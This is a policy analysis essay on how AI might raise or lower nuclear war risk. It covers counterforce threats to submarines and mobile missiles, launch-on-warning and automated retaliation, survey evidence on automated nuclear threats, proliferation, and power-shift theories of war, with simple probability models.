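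Speed matters most after a mistake. Suppose a conventional strike hits a nuclear site by accident. The victim's leaders will wait for some time, *D*, before they feel they must respond. Finding out what happened takes a time that varies but averages *C*. Let *n* be the expected number of such accidents in the war and *q* the chance that leaders would use nuclear weapons if they still believed the strike was deliberate when their time ran out. If clearing up the mistake is equally likely in any given hour, the chance of nuclear use by this route is roughly

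n × q × e^(−D/C)

Suppose a war has 10,000 strikes and one in 10,000 hits a nuclear site by accident, so *n* is 1. Let *C* be six hours and *q* be 1%. The strike count matches the first month of the war in Iran, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Time before leaders must respond | Chance that the mistake is still uncorrected | Chance of nuclear use by this route |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2% | 0.02% |
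| 6 hours | 37% | 0.37% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 0.85% |

Cutting the time from a day to an hour makes this kind of nuclear use about 46 times as likely, but its probability stays below 1%. If the war also carries a 10% chance of nuclear use for other reasons, such as a losing side's last resort, the shorter time accounts for only about 8% of the total risk, and most of the danger comes from the decision to fight. If *q* is 10% instead of 1%, the shorter time accounts for about 45% of the total.

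Leaders have some control over *D*. However fast the conventional fighting becomes, a government can wait for an explanation if it trusts its forces to survive, but not if it fears losing them within the hour. Some of this speed already exists, since militaries fought at this pace in Iran with the AI of 2026, so only further acceleration counts relative to a baseline in which AI stops improving now.

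The least certain number is *q*. Pakistan's leaders kept to conventional weapons after the strike on Nur Khan, which is some evidence that *q* is low. But one case of restraint is too little evidence to tell a 1% chance of nuclear use from a 10% chance. Speed would account for a minor part of the danger at 1% and nearly half of it at 10%.

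## AI-assisted threats to submarines, mobile missiles and other retaliatory forces

AI could undermine a government's trust in its own nuclear forces by helping a rival prepare a disarming strike, a counterforce attack thorough enough to prevent serious retaliation. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American research project of the late 1980s that tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time was not capable enough.

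Analysts disagree about whether future AI will enable a country to destroy an opponent's retaliatory forces in a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would have to solve several very hard problems at once while the defender worked to counter each solution. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s, because AI would make the necessary satellites, missiles and interceptors far cheaper.

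### Silos and bombers

Silos are easy to locate, so their only physical protection is their reinforced structure. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate missiles and better sensors were making it harder for states to protect and hide their arsenals. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their work, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017.

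Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives a similar comparison for American land-based missiles. Two warheads aimed at one silo had a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. In an attack on 200 silos, the average number of survivors falls from 42 to eight. Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because the first explosions could wreck any that arrived later. Better accuracy has greatly eased this problem. A third warhead per silo would reduce the average number of survivors to fewer than two, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others.

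Greater accuracy also makes an attack easier to contemplate. Halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power, and a very accurate warhead can explode in the air, which produces little or no fallout. Pimpale thinks such weapons could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. A strike that killed so few people would fall far short of a nuclear catastrophe, so most of the catastrophic risk comes from disarming strikes that fail.

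These gains in accuracy came before modern AI, so they don't count toward AI's share of the risk. Launch on warning still protects silos, but AI could weaken that protection. Pimpale considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but he thinks AI that finds software flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay one. Missiles fired on low paths from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, leaving little time to recover.

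Bombers on the ground are easier to destroy than silos. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed strategic bombers at their bases. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who put the price of each drone at $500. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. Russia still had its missiles and submarines, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a state would react to losing most of its deterrent.

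### Mobile missiles

A missile on a truck is safe as long as the attacker doesn't know where it has gone. If the truck drives at speed *v* and the attacker last saw it a time *t* ago, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(*vt*)². At 60 kilometers an hour, half an hour out of sight gives a circle of about 2,800 square kilometers, and five minutes gives one of about 79. Roads and terrain reduce both areas. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so observing the truck more often reduces the number of warheads needed to destroy it.

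AI would help find mobile missile launchers mainly by going through the images. Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have plenty of pictures for training a program to recognize them. Pimpale would add a large constellation of radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud.

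The countermeasures are cheap by comparison. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys and tunnels, or drive its missile launchers faster, since doubling their speed quadruples the area they could have reached. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, although the Belfer Center notes that sensors have improved a great deal since then.

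Geist and Lohn report that experts at 2017 workshops held by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, disagreed about whether AI could track missile launchers well enough to undermine retaliation. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that fool another. That group expected defenders to use similar techniques to fool the trackers.

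In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their missile trucks in garrisons, so Pimpale considers a surprise attack during a calm period the most feasible kind in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions. But leaders are most likely to consider a disarming strike during a crisis, when the trucks would probably have left their garrisons.

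### Missile submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets, and American ones are much harder than Russian or Chinese ones. American boats can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to detect, and they have to leave ports close to American allies. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that Russia and China compensate by keeping their boats in "bastions", waters near home that aircraft, warships and attack submarines can defend. The main threat there is American attack submarines, which numbered 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

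An attacker could use AI to combine sonar with magnetic sensors, which pick up the disturbance from a steel hull, and with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale also proposes satellites that fire pulses of light into the water to detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, though these would work only in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow it once it had been found.

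Submarines are becoming physically harder to hear because they are getting quieter while the oceans get noisier. Stefanick writes that the distance at which submarines can hear one another appears to be shrinking despite better signal processing, and nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has detected the other. Any detection software must also trade off missed submarines against false alarms. As with warnings of attack, most alarms are false when real targets are rare. A network that scanned ten million patches of ocean for ten submarines and wrongly flagged one empty patch in 10,000 would report about 1,000 false contacts and at most ten real ones. Drones could check each contact, but the submarines would keep moving and the defender could add decoys.

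In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the same sensors help the defender. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean that a rival patrols.

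Others expect submarines to become easier to find. A 2025 article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI and connected sensors could make the oceans far more transparent by the 2030s. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, says in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". According to Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, China is building a five-layer sensor network from the seabed to space. But that network covers the western Pacific, where it can protect China's own submarines, and American missile submarines have most of two oceans to hide in.

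Faster science could make all of these forecasts wrong. *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would make a century of progress by 2040, before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. One possible advance is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside a laboratory. By early 2026, AI had shown promise in the search for such materials but had not produced a confirmed breakthrough.

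The tenfold figure is a thought experiment, and undersea sensing is a poor candidate for that kind of acceleration. Engineers have to test a submarine detector at sea, against real boats and in real weather, whereas AI can produce mathematics inside a data center. Pimpale accepts that even unlimited intelligence would eventually have to wait for experiments. Still, Sanchez judged technologies that people already debate, not those that researchers might discover between 2050 and 2100.

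### The chance that one submarine survives

Missing a single boat could be disastrous for an attacker, since it might carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has a probability *q* of finding and destroying each of *n* submarines, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*ⁿ. With ten submarines at sea, a 90% chance against each still leaves a 65% chance that one or more survive:

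| Chance of destroying each of ten submarines | All ten destroyed | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent | 35% | 65% |
| 99%, independent | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9%, independent | 99% | 1% |
| 90% on average, with a likely shared flaw | 80% | 20% |

If the same country also has 100 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance against each of the 110 targets would still have a 67% chance of missing at least one. A country with only one submarine at sea, as Britain normally has, is much more vulnerable, because an attacker with a 90% chance of finding that boat has the same chance of removing the whole deterrent on patrol.

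The bottom row of the table drops the assumption of independence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that every boat in the class shares a flaw, perhaps a noisy pump with a distinctive sound, that lets an attacker who knows about it find all ten. Without the flaw, the attacker has a 50% chance against each boat. The average chance per boat is still 90%, but the chance of destroying the entire fleet rises from 35% to 80%.

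Shared flaws matter even more when detection is usually poor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten submarines in a fleet share a flaw. An attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each boat if the flaw exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which averages to about 19% per boat. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would destroy all ten about once in 17 million attempts. Because the boats either all have the flaw or all lack it, the chance is about 9%.

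From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces trailed noisy Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments. The Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy how easy its boats were to hear, according to CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because they can go from being a country's safest weapons to its most vulnerable without any sign of the change. He recommends a mixture of hardened and mobile forces, so that no single discovery defeats them all.

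If an attacker relies on one AI system to interpret all its sensor data, a defender who learns to deceive that system can hide every submarine at once. An attacker might believe it has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, which would give it a 99% chance of destroying all ten. If there is also a 10% chance that the defender has secretly defeated the system, the chance of destroying all ten drops to 89%. Better sensors can't raise that chance above the probability that the system works at all, and the attacker can't test whether it works without attacking.

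### Command links and missile defenses

An attacker who can't find every weapon might try to stop the launch orders. The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system has more than 150 components, and some states' command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a system, and also the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down more weapons, but it would require lasting, undetected access to some of the best-protected networks in the world.

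Cutting communication links to nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system and then chose Perimeter, which passes launch authority to officers in the field if the leadership stops responding. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian media say Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI.

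Missiles that survive an attack and launch must still get past missile defenses. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, stopping one warhead with 99% confidence takes six interceptors, so the whole stock could cover about seven warheads. That assumes the defense can tell warheads from decoys, which are much cheaper to build than interceptors. AI could help tell them apart, but a rival can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt its training data.

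Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable, though at any moment most of them would be on the wrong side of the planet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the same debate, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and that a modern missile with a faster boost would take many times more. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one place, or 12 missiles that each needed five times as many interceptors. They would be useful mainly against the few missiles that survive a first strike.

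### What an AI lead could buy

Pimpale's argument depends more on cost than on new physics. He thinks a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive in practice, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by automating the intellectual work behind it. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on making and launching their products.

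Those figures support a smaller saving than he claims. If AI made all the research and office work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the cost of making and launching things would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Some of that is possible, because the prices of parts also include intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Mass production would lower costs further. But a tenfold saving would require transforming factories and suppliers, which usually takes longer than adopting software.

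His missile defense example needs an even bigger change. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, and says that building interceptors becomes rational once their cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the two cost the same, and the retaliating side could still add cheap decoys.

Much also depends on whether rivals have time to adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect its rivals to use such a period to protect themselves, often with simple measures that don't require advanced AI. They acknowledge that a very fast advance in AI could leave rivals vulnerable before they adapt. They also point out that a rival would see new satellites and sensor networks, but might not notice better software for analyzing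 data that the attacker already collects.

An attacker faces a trade-off between secrecy and missile defense that neither side of the debate stresses. Software alone is the easiest preparation to hide, but it provides no missile defense, so the first strike would have to be almost perfect. Defenses that can intercept the surviving missiles make the strike less demanding, but they take years to build and rivals can see the construction. The most dangerous case is therefore one in which a state has already built the satellites and interceptors for other reasons, and AI then suddenly makes them much more effective.

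*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two. It treats nuclear weapons as a way to buy time, which helps only a country that can use that time to improve its own AI. It argues that China could probably keep its deterrent, Russia would slowly fall behind for lack of a domestic AI industry, and smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger. Ranking countries this way fits the evidence better than a single conclusion about deterrence. Several independent obstacles protect the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals for at least the next two decades, but a state with a few dozen missiles and no submarines on patrol has far less protection.

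### Why vulnerable forces make war more likely

Suppose a leader believes there is a probability *p* that a rival is about to attack. Let *L* be the number of deaths the leader expects if the rival strikes first, and *R* the deaths from the rival's retaliation if the leader strikes first. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first means fewer expected deaths on the leader's own side when

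p > R/L

Suppose a leader expects a rival's first strike to kill 50 million of their country's people, and the rival's forces are secure enough to kill 40 million in retaliation if the leader strikes first. Striking first would reduce the country's expected deaths only if the leader were more than 80% sure of an attack. If AI makes the rival's forces so vulnerable that retaliation would kill only 5 million, the threshold drops to 10%. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side's fear of a first strike increases the other's.

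This model leaves out moral restraint and doubts about the estimates, but it shows why an imperfect strike could still be tempting. Many academics think partial success is worthless, since even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The more a government believes in damage limitation, the more a partial improvement from AI matters.

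Analysts call the pressure on the weaker side "use it or lose it". The phrase is slightly misleading, because the prospect of losing a weapon is not in itself a reason to fire it. A small arsenal can't disarm a superpower, and using it invites destruction. The pressure makes more sense when a conventional war is already destroying the weapons one by one, because a government might fire a few to frighten the enemy into stopping while it still has some left. These attacks on nuclear weapons could begin by accident. In a war over Taiwan, American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might also threaten the missile submarines in the same waters, a danger that Stefanick discusses.

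Geist and Lohn describe two other ways a threat to disarm a rival could lead to nuclear war. The rival could retaliate after a failed attempt, or the crisis could cause an accidental launch. They add that the tracking system only has to seem effective to be dangerous, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. The owner of a nearly effective system can be tempted to attack, and the victim would still have weapons to fire back.

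Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to improve deception as well as detection, for instance by operating underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. A leader who suspects that half the targets are fakes has less reason to strike first. The same uncertainty could frighten a defender that no longer knows whether its own forces are safe, so the net effect on the risk of war is unclear.

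### Coercion without war

If one side's superiority became complete and obvious, the weaker side might surrender instead of fighting. Geist and Lohn note that a state can win a crisis in advance if its rivals fear that it could disarm them. Pimpale compares secret and public preparations for a disarming strike. Secret preparations help the attacker only if it fights a nuclear war, whereas a public buildup might persuade the weaker state to give in without any deaths.

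A state that proves it can threaten a rival's retaliatory forces helps the rival protect them. Once the Soviet Union learned that its submarines were noisy, it made them quieter. Revealing how a state tracks a rival's submarines would prompt the rival to adapt in the same way, but if the state kept the method secret, nobody might believe its threats. Public coercion would therefore work best with an advantage that the rival can see but can't counter, such as an overwhelming missile shield.

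Even then, the stronger state might demand too much. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a gradual approach in which the leading power makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Nobody can be sure which demand a leader will refuse, since that may depend on domestic politics or personal honor. Fetter and Glaser (2005), in *Counterforce Revisited*, warned that relying on counterforce to support a more assertive American foreign policy would increase the probability of nuclear war. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept it.

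The effect on total nuclear risk depends on how often AI makes an arsenal vulnerable and how much that changes the risk of war. If there is a 10% chance that AI advances after 2026 put the survival of some nuclear state's retaliatory forces in serious doubt by 2100, and this raises the century's risk of nuclear catastrophe by half, such threats account for about 5% of the total risk. With a 40% chance and a doubling of the risk, they account for 29%. The research on submarines supports the lower figure for wars among the three largest powers before about 2050. The overall estimate should be somewhat higher because smaller arsenals are more vulnerable and the submarine studies barely cover the second half of the century. The possibility that one state achieves complete superiority and its rivals accept it lowers the estimate, since nuclear risk could then be even lower than if AI had stopped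 advancing.

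## Changes in arsenals and launch policy made from fear of a rival's AI

A government can react to a rival's AI years before anyone knows whether it works. Missile silos and submarines take so long to plan and build that a state that waits for proof its forces are exposed might be too late to protect them. Many specialists doubt that AI will make large arsenals vulnerable soon, but planners in Beijing can't inspect American targeting software, so they have to allow for the chance that the specialists are wrong. The warheads they add and the launch procedures they speed up as a precaution will remain in place even if the feared capability never arrives.

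### More warheads

Fear that AI will make a rival's first strike slightly more effective can justify a much larger arsenal. Suppose planners want ten warheads to survive a first strike. If the rival can destroy 95% of their warheads, they need 200. If they fear that AI will raise that share to 97.5%, they need 400.

A larger force makes a disarming strike less attractive to the rival, which lowers the risk of deliberate war. It also lets its owner wait when a warning is doubtful, which lowers the risk of inadvertent war. But more weapons need more transport, maintenance and guarding, which creates more chances for an accident. Any war that starts is also more likely to kill 10 million people.

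The rival may also respond. Perry World House names American worries about China's buildup, along with Russia's war in Ukraine, as key obstacles to extending New START. So warheads that China may have built for its own safety helped end the limits on American and Russian arsenals.

### Launching on warning

The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) concludes that China is probably moving to launch on warning while keeping its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The two policies conflict if a warning is false, because China would then use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

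Such a policy makes a disarming strike harder, but it also adds a way for war to start by mistake. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once every nine years and leaders would fire on one such alarm in 1,000. The policy then adds about 0.011 percentage points to the yearly chance of nuclear war, or about 0.8 points between 2027 and 2100. It lowers the total risk only if it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than that. If the rival never seriously considered attacking, the policy only adds risk.

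China's priorities could make its false alarms more dangerous. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese writings on AI. The Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. Missing fewer attacks usually means accepting more false alarms. The Jamestown article also mentions official praise for a Rocket Force research director who removed security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers still discuss the risk of false alarms.

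### Pre-delegation and automated retaliation

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can authorize lower-ranking commanders in advance to launch, which analysts call pre-delegation. An attacker then gains less by killing the leaders, so a deliberate first strike becomes less tempting. But more people can order an unauthorized launch, and a commander who has lost contact with the capital may mistake a communications failure for an attack.

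Once someone switched on Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker only if it detected an explosion and then found no working link to the leadership. The official could still decide not to fire.

Perimeter required an actual explosion, so a false satellite warning caused by sunlight could not trigger it. It may also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since Soviet leaders could expect retaliation even if they died. A system that fired on early-warning data would lose both advantages. Without the official in the bunker, nobody could do as Petrov did in 1983 and refuse to act on a false alarm.

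Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own dead hand. Supporters of such systems usually argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond. Nearly all scholars, including those most open to automation, see a substantial risk in taking humans out of the launch decision.

### Automated threats as a tool of coercion

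The Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use automation offensively, by invading a neighbor and threatening an automatic nuclear launch if anyone intervenes. An ordinary nuclear threat against NATO is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. An automated system wouldn't take that retaliation into account unless someone programmed it to. Handing over the decision can therefore make the threat more believable, because the leader gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

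The evidence comes from three survey experiments in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026). British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

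In the two public samples, each participant read only one version. Members of Parliament read both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one:

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway | Perceived chance of accidental Russian use |
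|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. The result may have been weaker in the second experiment because it left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, but they found no significant effect on either in the first experiment.

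The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling, because the politicians were more willing to back down even though they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but a nine-point effect in one sample of 117 people is weak support for a general rule. A real target would also have to judge whether the system was switched on and whether Putin could secretly override it, while participants in the experiment were given this information.

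Even if the effect is real, it would rarely make automation safe. Suppose the politicians' nine-point shift carried over to NATO's behavior, so that its chance of defying the threat fell from 50% to 41%. Automation would then reduce the danger from defiance only if it multiplied the chance of a launch after defiance by less than 1.22 (50/41). If that chance rose from 5% to 50%, the overall chance of nuclear use would rise from 2.5% to 20.5%, before counting accidents. Leaders know this too, and most would hesitate to give up control of a decision that could destroy their own country.

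Automated nuclear launch depends little on future AI. Engineers could have connected seismic sensors to missiles in the 1980s, and a reckless government could automate a launch with 2026 software. Further advances would matter mainly by making leaders more confident in such a system.

### The reasons that governments and analysts give

Chinese researchers have made the most direct link between AI and nuclear posture. They argue, according to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), that American surveillance using AI could find China's land- and sea-based launchers and expose them to precise conventional or nuclear strikes, and that AI could also improve American missile defenses. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes the expected response, which is for China to make its missiles more mobile and better able to penetrate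 defenses.

These two accounts probably rely on the same text. Yuan cites a 2025 article in the journal *Global Review*, and the Jamestown article cites a March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which publishes that journal. Yuan's footnote for the claim that American military AI would fuel an arms race reads only "Chinese sources here".

Other Chinese analysts are less worried. Some, cited by Jamestown, note that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy reinforced silos and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarizes a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which argued that a state could answer the threat from AI by strengthening its silos. That would protect its missiles without shortening anyone's time to decide whether to launch.

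China's official explanations are vaguer. A government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. The stated purpose is to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, which could cover almost any danger. The paper also says China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires (Liang 2026).

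A state's nuclear posture can also lead it to adopt AI. A state that plans to launch on warning has to process a lot of sensor data quickly, and Jamestown notes that this gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI. The presence of AI in a new Chinese warning system therefore would not show that China built the system out of fear of American AI.

Official complaints are much more specific about Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in January 2025. In a joint statement that May, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing and Moscow said the plan rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons, which is that when one side builds a shield, the other needs more missiles to be sure of retaliating. They also warned that the plan would encourage "left-of-launch" attacks, which disable missiles before they take off. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden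 Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports that they accused Washington of seeking a "first strike" capability. A year later they called the shield "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. Some American analysts share the concern, including Lamb and Grego (2026) in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

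AI could make a missile shield like Golden Dome more effective, so part of the fear of Golden Dome may be fear of AI. But thousands of interceptors in orbit would alarm Beijing whatever software guided them. Golden Dome also came too late to explain why China's stockpile has doubled since 2019, though it could still affect how large the stockpile grows. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a projection of about 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035.

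Russia's changes seem to have causes other than fear of a rival's AI. Starchak (2026) argues in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization* that Putin mainly wanted an advantage over the West and strengthened the nuclear threat to get it. Russia's new underwater drones and nuclear-powered cruise missiles are meant to evade missile defenses.

American officials mostly talk about the size of China's arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes Christopher Yeaw, who told the UN Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's much lower forecast for 2030, unless Yeaw meant only deployed weapons. Schneider adds that the United States had not increased its deployed nuclear weapons by July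 2026.

### New nuclear states

In March 2026, France announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. Allies that stop trusting American protection can seek that kind of reassurance or build their own weapons. An article by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, traces foreign distrust of the United States to its political polarization, whichever party is in power. That explanation doesn't involve AI, but AI could add to distrust among allies if automated threats worked. Estonia, for example, would have reason to worry if such threats made British politicians less willing to defend it.

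AI also affects how easily a state could build a bomb in secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that language models could replace some of the scarce expertise needed to design a warhead or arrange the centrifuges that enrich uranium. With 3D printing, a state might make parts that export controls stop it from buying. But AI can also help expose a secret program by searching satellite images for hidden facilities, spotting suspicious purchases in trade records and flagging anomalies in inspectors' video. Making the nuclear material remains the most visible step because it usually needs large facilities or produces detectable emissions, while a small laboratory can be enough to assemble the weapon.

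Allison and Herzog model the contest as the gap between two scores, one for evading detection and one for detecting. They start evasion at 20 and detection at 50 to reflect the view that detectors are ahead today. Commercial AI then drives evasion up a smooth S-shaped curve, while detection improves in jumps after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. Two doublings would take evasion to 80, so detection would have to improve by more than 60% to stay ahead. The scores are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

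On a more skeptical view, states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programs. AI can explain enrichment to a government, but the government still has to obtain uranium, build the plant and keep it hidden for years. If a few states did succeed, their first arsenals would be small and easy to attack, which would give those states strong reasons to delegate launch authority in advance or launch early.

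### How much of the change since 2020 is due to AI

China is the only country where fear of AI has plausibly affected nuclear posture so far, and even there it is a minor cause. China's leaders had long considered their older silo-based missiles vulnerable, according to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*. Satellite images had revealed China's new silo fields by 2021, before the current wave of AI. Chinese writers were already discussing AI's threat to nuclear forces by 2018, so this fear could have contributed, but American missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons were enough to cause alarm on their own. A reasonable guess is that fear of AI accounts for about 5% of China's buildup and its move toward launch on warning, and for almost none of the changes in Russia, France and the United States.

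The effect could grow as AI improves. Suppose there is a 25% chance that fear of future AI leads a major nuclear state to adopt launch on warning or automated retaliation when it otherwise would not have, and that this raises the century's risk of nuclear catastrophe by 15%. The fear would then account for about 4% of the total risk. With a 50% chance and a 30% increase, it would account for 13%. The lower figure is easier to defend because some frightened governments will choose stronger silos or more mobile missiles, which can make war less likely. Part of that 4% overlaps with the estimate for real threats to retaliatory forces, since a government that adopts launch on warning may be right about its rival's AI.

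## Rapid shifts in national power as a cause of great-power war

A government that fears a rival's future AI can build more warheads, or it can go to war before the rival becomes stronger. It might choose war even if its nuclear forces were safe and its warning systems worked perfectly.

### Why a declining state might fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that weigh the costs of war ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement would almost always leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can offer a fair settlement today, but it can't commit to honoring it once it is strong enough to demand more, because no higher authority holds states to their promises.

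The declining state fears the bad bargain it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given Saddam Hussein considerable leverage over the American economy.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

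Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is how much the rising state's bargaining power will grow. The right side is the two states' combined losses from war, which they avoid by staying at peace.

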